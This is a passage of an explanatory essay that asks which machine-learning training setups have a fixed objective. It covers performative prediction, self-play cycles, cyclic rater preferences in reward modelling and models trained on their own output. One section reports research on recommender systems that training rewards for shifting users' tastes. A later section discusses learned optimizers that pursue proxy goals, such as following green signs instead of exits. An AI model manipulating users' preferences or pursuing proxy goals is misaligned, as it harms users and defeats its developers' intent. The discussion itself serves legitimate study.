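| Direct method that uses trial and error | Not fully converged after a million samples | Failed to reach useful accuracy |

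The first direct method had an advantage because the simulated applicants responded in the simple way it assumes. The result shows that the gap between stable and optimal models can matter in a plausible setting, but it does not show how large the gap is for actual lenders.

### Why retraining has no optimization principle

We can also ask whether any function of the models alone predicts the result of retraining under every constraint. A model can "invade" if it has a lower loss than the deployed model on the deployed model's data. In the example with a mean of 1 + εθ, a model can invade if it is closer to that mean than the deployed model is. The next table compares two pairs of models and marks the closer model in each pair in bold.

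| ε | Deployed model | Mean of its data | Deployed model's distance from mean | Other model's distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.90 | **0.10** | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.05 | **0.05** | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.02** |
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | **0.04** |

Neither model can replace the other at ε = 0.5, as with driving on the left or the right, while each can replace the other at ε = −0.5, as with the sex ratio. Either result rules out ranking the models, so retraining has no optimization principle.

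Performative risk still has a minimum, and it is lower for 2.1 than for 1.8 and lower for 0.72 than for 0.6. But if 1.8 and 2.1 are the only models available, retraining keeps whichever the developer deployed first. If only 0.6 and 0.72 are available, it alternates between them forever. When every number is available, retraining in this example reaches the model with the lowest performative risk, which is 2 for ε = 0.5 and 0.67 for ε = −0.5. Performative risk is therefore like the function −(b − 2.30)² in the birth-rate model. Its optimum matches the outcome when every value is available, but it can fail to predict the outcome when the choice is limited.

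The deployed model affects the data only through their mean. But a higher mean reduces the loss of models whose predictions are too high and increases the loss of those whose predictions are too low, so any given model does best at an intermediate mean. The acidity of the pond prevented a ranking of the algae for the same reason.

Even weak feedback destroys the ranking. In a pairwise invasibility plot of this example, the second neutral line has a slope of 2ε − 1. A ranking requires this line to cross the diagonal at a right angle, which happens only if ε = 0. In that case, the data have a fixed mean of 1, and models closer to 1 rank higher.

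Mutual invasion does not lead to branching here. On the stable model's own data, every other model has a higher loss, so the stable model is at a fitness peak, not a minimum. Two models also cannot coexist when a developer deploys only one at a time.

### Minimizing performative risk directly

To find an optimal model, a developer must account for how deployment will change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk: *learning*, which fits the current data better, and *steering*, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. Retraining uses only learning. Natural selection is similar, because a rare mutant's success depends on the current environment, not on the one it would create.

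Performative risk may have several local minima, even if the loss on fixed data has only one. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, if ε is at most γ/(2β) and data from an average of two models do not cause higher losses than a mixture of the two models' own data. This threshold for ε is half the one for retraining. If the model only shifts the data in proportion to its parameters, performative risk can be convex however strong the effect. In the squared-loss example, performative risk has a single minimum at −5 when ε = 1.2, although retraining moves away from that value.

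A developer can look for the minimum by trial and error, deploying slightly altered models and moving in whichever direction lowers the loss. With d parameters, this takes about d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest performative risk. The alternative in the simulation is to estimate how the data respond to the model and then calculate the best model, which takes about d/Δ samples. With 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, trial and error needs a million samples and the alternative needs a thousand. In the squared-loss example with ε = 1.2, deploying 0 and 1 would produce means of 1 and 2.2. With enough data from these two trials, the developer could infer that the mean is 1 + 1.2θ and that the optimal model is −5.

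Another method avoids deploying models that cannot beat the current one. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues noted in 2022 that data from one deployment are enough to calculate any other model's loss on those data. Sensitivity then limits how much that loss could change if the other model were deployed. For example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.9 on the current data, and deploying it could lower that loss by at most 0.2. Its performative risk would be at least 0.7, so there is no reason to try it if the current model's performative risk is 0.5.

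A model can have low performative risk and still be bad for the people it makes predictions about. For example, a lender could reduce its prediction errors by making more borrowers default predictably. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

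### Several competing predictors

Navigation apps jointly determine how busy the roads are, so each app's data depend on every app's model. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium for this situation. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each developer's model is the best one for the data that the current models produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by deploying a different model, even counting how that model would change the data. Under mild assumptions, repeated retraining efficiently finds a performatively stable equilibrium. Efficient methods for finding a Nash equilibrium require a further condition on how the developers' losses interact.

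Competition can make retraining unstable. Suppose two firms predict the same quantity, and its mean is 1 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their predictions. If the second firm keeps its model fixed, the first firm's predictions converge as it retrains, because the mean's sensitivity to them is 0.6, which is less than 1. If both start at 0 and retrain at the same time, their predictions go to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and keep rising, because their combined effect is 1.2, which is more than 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends its stability results from one learner to any number of learners with essentially the same proof.

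Competition can also limit steering. In 2022, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner defined a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it can cause in participants' data by changing its algorithm. In their simple model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer identical services have none because users can switch.

### When users leave

Predictions can also change who uses a system. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, model groups of users that grow when the system predicts accurately for them and shrink when it does not. A group's fitness is the accuracy of the system's predictions for it, and the developer may retrain the system as the mix of groups changes.

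If the developer never retrains, the group with the highest accuracy takes over. Overall accuracy rises, although the model has not improved, because the remaining users are easier to predict. In this case the groups have a fixed ranking.

Retraining can make the outcome depend on the starting point. Suppose a developer has only two models to choose from, one that is 90% accurate for group A and 70% for group B, and another with those figures reversed. The developer chooses whichever is more accurate overall, so the group that starts out larger gets 90% accuracy and grows until the other disappears. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the developer always deploys the most accurate available model, only one group survives in any stable outcome.

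Overall accuracy keeps rising in this model, but it is not an optimization principle for the groups, because it depends on the current mix of users. In the example, either group can exclude the other if it starts out larger, so the groups have no ranking. Evolution here still maximizes a function of the population's state.

Real training methods can let groups coexist, because they do not maximize accuracy exactly. In one experiment, Saig and Rosenfeld divided images of handwritten digits into two groups, one with four times as many even as odd digits and the other with the reverse. They gave 20% of the images in each group's more common classes the wrong label. A neural network that largely memorized its training data had a single equilibrium, in which both groups survived. Its accuracy was 80.4%, while even perfect recognition would have reached only 84% because of the wrong labels. Their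 analysis of a simpler memorizing method suggests that the groups coexist because each group's errors are mostly on its own common digits, so a model trained on one group can be more accurate for the other.

A group can disappear even when keeping both groups would make the model more accurate. In a second experiment, one group consisted of ordinary photographs and the other of their mirror images. Accuracy was 93.5% when the two groups were equally large and 92.6% when only one remained, but any small imbalance led to the loss of a group. Swapping the groups' weights in training prevented this. If the groups made up 60% and 40% of users, for instance, the developer would weight them as 40% and 60%. These experiments used real images and networks, but Saig and Rosenfeld simulated the changes in group size.

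### Evidence from the field

The experiments described so far simulated how people respond to predictions. Field studies measure how real people respond, and one difficulty is separating the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test for performativity in a system that warns schools across Wisconsin about students at risk of dropping out. If the warnings lead to effective help, they should be self-negating, meaning that a high predicted risk makes a student less likely to drop out. The test models each student's outcome with the prediction as an additional input. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do not give the result.

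Such a test needs predictions to vary in ways that the students' records do not explain. If a smooth formula calculates each prediction from the records, similar students always get similar predictions, so comparing their outcomes cannot isolate the effect of the predictions. Random variation in the predictions would solve this. A sharp cutoff can also help, because students just above and just below it have almost identical records but get different warnings.

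Statisticians have begun to study what can be inferred from data that predictions have altered. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to construct confidence intervals and test hypotheses from such data. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study whether a model that works for existing users will also work for new ones. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population negates them, so the model looks accurate in the sample and fails elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrate their bounds with data on job-training programmes that used predictions to assign people.

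Seasons, policies and markets also alter data, which makes performativity even harder to measure. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines these outside changes with the model's own effect, and no longer treats convergence to a fixed model as the only goal. If outside forces raise the mean by a further 0.1 every round in the squared-loss example with ε = 0.5, the stable model rises by 0.2 a round. The retrained model eventually trails it by a constant 0.4, much as the population in Grafen's model follows a moving optimum.

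## Which machine-learning training setups have a fixed objective

Retraining a model on data that it has changed has no optimization principle. We can apply the theorem to other training setups by treating the current model as the resident and a slightly changed version as the mutant. The environment is everything else that determines whether training keeps the change, such as data, opponents or human raters. A training setup has a fixed objective if a single function, which depends only on the model, scores all models so that one can replace another exactly when it scores higher.

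Nobody seems to have published an application of Metz and colleagues' theorem to machine learning, so the mapping used here is original. The worked numbers are also original unless a source is named. The closest work comes from game theory. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) argues that "evolution is not, generically, optimization" and that only narrow classes of games reduce exactly to optimization. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020), which studies agents whose game evolves with them, cites Heino and colleagues' article on frequency dependence.

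| Training setup | Environment | Does the current model change it? | Is there one ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and loss | The data | No | Yes |
| Reward minus a running average | The average | Yes | Yes |
| Self-play | The opponent | Yes | Only if the game has no cycles |
| Frozen reward model | The reward model | No | Yes |
| Reward model retrained on current answers | The reward model | Yes | Only if single scores describe raters' choices |
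| Recommender that shifts users' tastes | The users | Yes | Depends on how the developer compares recommenders |
| Training on the model's own output | The output | Yes | No |

### Fixed data and moving baselines

When the data and the loss are fixed, there is no feedback from the model to the objective. Each model has one average loss, and a change is an improvement exactly when it lowers that loss. This holds for any set of feasible models, so the negative of the loss is an optimization principle. Training may still stop at a local minimum, just as evolution by small steps may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

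In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to rewards. Its actions affect which situations it meets next, so its data change as it learns. But if the task and the reward formula are fixed, each *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, has one expected reward regardless of which policy came before it, so policies can be ranked by expected reward. In performative prediction, by contrast, retraining tests a new model on data that the old model produced, so the new model's score depends on the old model.

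Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a *baseline*, often the current policy's average reward, from each reward. Suppose the current policy averages 6 points and two alternatives would average 7 and 9. Their advantages over the baseline are 1 and 3. Once training reaches the 9-point policy, the baseline rises to 9, and the 6-point and 7-point policies have advantages of −3 and −2. A policy's average advantage over its own baseline is always zero, just as a resident's growth rate is zero in its own environment. The baseline acts like crowding that adds the same death rate to every type, so it does not change the policies' ranking by average reward.

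Some methods also divide the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which can destroy the ranking of policies. Suppose policy X answers question 1 correctly 50% of the time and question 2 90% of the time, while policy Y has 92% and 52%. Y has the higher average, 72% against 70%. The standard deviation of X's pass-or-fail rewards is 0.5 on question 1 and 0.3 on question 2. In X's environment, Y gains 0.42/0.5 on question 1 and loses 0.38/0.3 on question 2, a net loss of 0.43. X also has a net loss in Y's environment, so neither can replace the other. The baseline is one environmental variable, and each question's standard deviation adds another.

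### Self-play in games with and without cycles

In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent is its environment. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when this leads to steady improvement. G(Y,X) measures how well agent Y does against agent X, for example as Y's win rate minus 50%. One player's gain is the other's loss, so G(Y,X) = −G(X,Y).

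A game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating f and

G(Y,X) = f(Y) − f(X).

It is *monotonic* if G is an increasing function of this difference, as in the Elo chess rating system. In a *cyclic* game, each agent's average result against all agents is zero, so an agent that beats some agents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

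In a monotonic game, Y beats X exactly when f(Y) is higher than f(X). This is the theorem's sign condition, where ψ is f and φ is minus the opponent's rating. Some games with a cyclic part also meet this condition. The next table splits the results of three agents into monotonic and cyclic parts, in percentage points above or below 50%.

| | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
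| A against B | +5 | +5 | 60% |
| B against C | +5 | +5 | 60% |
| A against C | +10 | −5 | 55% |

A ranks above B and B above C, but no set of Elo ratings fits the results. From the first two rows, the Elo formula would predict that A beats C 69% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games also have a ranking but no consistent ratings. If the cyclic part were 12 points instead of 5, C would beat A 52% of the time and there would be no ranking.

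Two agents cannot each beat the other, so the mutual invasion seen in branching and the sex ratio cannot occur here. Only ties and cycles can prevent a ranking of the agents.

Cycles arise easily in Colonel Blotto, one of the games Balduzzi and colleagues tested. Each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The division 5-0-5 beats 4-4-2, 6-3-1 beats 5-0-5, and 4-4-2 beats 6-3-1. An agent that learns to beat only its latest opponent could cycle through these three divisions forever while winning every new match. In the experiments, the final agent from self-play did worse than the populations from three other methods, which trained each new agent against a collection of earlier ones.

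### How cyclic are real games?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that games people enjoy have few cycles among very weak or very strong strategies and many in between. They sampled about 1,000 agents per game across a range of games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and found this pattern in nine real games. The agents were mostly search programs of varying depth, which may not represent how people play.

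They also proved that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play this way, but an optimization principle has to hold under every constraint on the strategies, including one that allows only the strategies in this cycle. Go therefore has no optimization principle in the strict sense. Among strong strategies, a single ranking may still be a good approximation, as under Metz and Geritz's weak frequency dependence.

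This may explain why self-play has produced such strong Go and chess programs. In Czarnecki and colleagues' learning experiments, small populations of agents cycled through strategies, while populations above a critical size, which varied between games, almost always reached the best ones. A large enough population contains an agent that can beat each style of play at its level, so a new agent that beats them all must be playing at a higher level.

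Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used over a billion records of online games and found the most cycles at middle ratings, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) found cycles in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), in self-play and in more than 10,000 games between people.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that try to crash one another in a simulated computer. When each new program had to beat the last ten winners instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%. Including more past winners makes the objective more nearly fixed, because each new winner is a smaller share of the opponents that the next program faces.

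Self-play for language models often involves two roles, such as setting questions and answering them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model learns both. *SPADE* (2026) describes a related method that rewards the question-setter for questions the solver gets right only some of the time. A weak solver might get half the easy questions right and none of the hard ones, in which case easy questions earn more reward. Hard questions would earn more with a strong solver that gets every easy question right and half the hard ones. The ranking of questions by reward is therefore not fixed, because it depends on the solver.

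Such training can also return to old questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play between a question-setter and a solver may collapse after early gains. One cause it identifies is that developers require variety only within each batch, so the question-setter can cycle through the same kinds of question across batches.

### Three groups of raters and no best answer

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices, and reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score. The reward model usually relies on the formula behind Elo ratings, which assumes that answers can be ranked.

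Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together they form a cycle. A reward model can't match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Every rater is consistent, so the problem comes from combining their preferences. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

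*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Training then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred answer. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

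The two approaches respond differently to a small change in group sizes. If group 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A has the highest average win rate, so a model that maximizes reward always answers A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. The equilibrium hardly changes, with A and C at 34% each and B at 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects diverse preferences. One possible objection is that choosing at random among three answers does not give each user their favorite.

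Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximizing a reward. According to Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, a standard model of selection in such games circles a mixed equilibrium without approaching it, and moves away from it in discrete time. Munos and colleagues' main method avoids this by comparing the current policy with a blend of itself and the policy that training started from, and converges to an equilibrium of a slightly modified game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that plain self-play on preferences also converges under some conditions, but identifies a possible instability and proposes a more stable version.

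### How common are cyclic preferences?

The probability of a cycle depends heavily on what one assumes about raters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three raters rank the answers at random, this probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three raters and three answers, it is only 12 in 216, or about 6%. Real raters agree more than random ones, which should make cycles rarer.

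*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in test results. It used measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length, rather than people's judgments, as votes on which of two language models was better, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. The procedure tried every set of three measures and every set of three models, and a subject counted if it had a single cycle, so the figure shows only that cycles are easy to find.

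Language models' own choices can be cyclic too, which matters because developers also use them as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles much as the Condorcet paradox does. A model may follow different consistent orderings in different answers, which makes the combined answers look inconsistent. None of these results measures how often people's preferences among language-model answers form cycles, so it is unclear how much ordinary reward models lose in practice.

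### Reward models that change during training

A developer who trains a reward model once and then freezes it has a fixed objective, even if the raters' preferences are cyclic. But Munos and colleagues show that the reward model's scores depend on which answers the raters compared. If the developer keeps retraining the reward model on the language model's latest answers, the objective can change as the language model changes.

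The next table uses the three equal groups of raters. The language model gives one answer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The developer fits a reward model to comparisons of these answers.

| Most common answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.48 | **+0.48** |
| C | −0.48 | **+0.48** | 0 |
| B | **+0.48** | 0 | −0.48 |

The reward model gives the highest score to the answer that beats the most common one, so training moves the language model from A to C, then to B, and back to A. If the developer freezes the reward model after the first round, training stops at C, although two thirds of raters prefer B to C. If one score per answer described the raters' choices exactly, retraining would recover the same scores each time.

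The same reasoning applies when a language model judges its own answers, as in the self-rewarding models that *SPADE* describes. If the model only becomes stricter with all answers, its standard acts like a baseline and the ranking stays the same, but if it starts to rank the answers differently, the objective changes.

### Recommenders and models that train on their own output

A recommender system can change what its users like. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues studied when training rewards a system for doing this. The next example gives the share of recommendations that users click on, for two feeds and two kinds of user.

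| | Users accustomed to the balanced feed | Users accustomed to the sensational feed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | **10%** | 7% |
| Sensational feed | 8% | **12%** |

If the developer compares the feeds for a day on the same users, whichever feed came first wins, so there is no ranking. Suppose instead that each feed has its own users for a year, and that people accustomed to the balanced feed take a month to get used to the sensational one. The sensational feed then averages 11.7% and the balanced one 10%. Each feed now has a single score that includes the effect of changing its users' tastes, so the developer has a fixed objective that rewards changing them.

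Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. Systems that learned only from immediate results could still come to exploit changes in their environment if an outer process copied the more successful learners. Moving learners between environments could reduce this, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

A different problem with training on a model's own output is that it doesn't rank models. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, a new model fitted to a very large sample of its answers will also say "yes" 70% of the time, because any other rate would fit those answers worse. The same holds for a model with any other rate, so whichever model generates the answers, training won't replace it with a different one.

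With smaller samples, chance has more influence on how common each answer becomes, like genetic drift in a small population. An answer that a model gives once in 1,000 times has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample's frequencies, the answer disappears permanently. Adding fresh human data counteracts these losses. If human answers make up 10% of each round's data, the new model moves a tenth of the way back to human frequencies every round. A fixed test, such as a program that checks proofs, also gives training a direction, because answers that pass replace those that fail.

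### Does a trained system maximize its objective?

Whether training has a fixed objective is a separate question from whether the trained system pursues one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a related distinction between the *base optimizer*, which is the training process, and a learned algorithm that may itself search for ways to achieve an objective.

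A fixed training objective does not determine what the trained agent pursues. Suppose a developer trains agents in mazes whose exit always has a green sign, with a fixed reward for reaching the exit. An agent that heads for exits and one that heads for green signs receive the same reward in training, so the objective does not favor one over the other. A third agent might have memorized the route through every training maze and pursue nothing.

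Conversely, each version of a game-playing program may search for the move most likely to win even if training went around in cycles. In that case, no score assigned to each version could rise throughout training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also gives a reason why varied tasks might favour systems that search. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on N tasks that need different solutions. It can spend f(x) on building a search ability of strength x, which helps with every task, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then benefits by

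x + (P − f(x))/N.

If, for illustration, P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is 0.5 for one task and 5 for ten. With ten tasks, search raises the benefit per task from 10 to 12.5. The argument assumes that building a search ability takes the same effort however many tasks there are, and it does not show what the resulting system would search for.

*Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) starts from the principle that every evolving system minimizes some loss function. This does not contradict the theorem, because the loss may contain quantities that change over time, while an optimization principle has to depend on the traits alone. In the example of the retrained reward model, the language model improves its current score in every round yet returns to where it started.

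If training has settled and conditions stay the same, one can often predict a trained system's behaviour by working out what would earn the most reward. This is the best argument for calling the system a maximizer, and optimization models support the same argument for animals.

The description becomes less useful as conditions change. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues also evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program. But each evolved program defeated or tied with only 28% of them on average, so success against one opponent was a poor predictor of success against the rest. At a mixed equilibrium, the description is almost uninformative even in fixed conditions. When a language model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, every policy does equally well against it,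 so maximization does not predict which policy the model will follow.

Developers can test what a system pursues by changing conditions that were always the same in training. In the maze example, they would move the green sign away from the exit. The agent that pursues exits would ignore the sign, and the one that pursues signs would follow it. The agent that had memorized its routes would get lost in a new maze.
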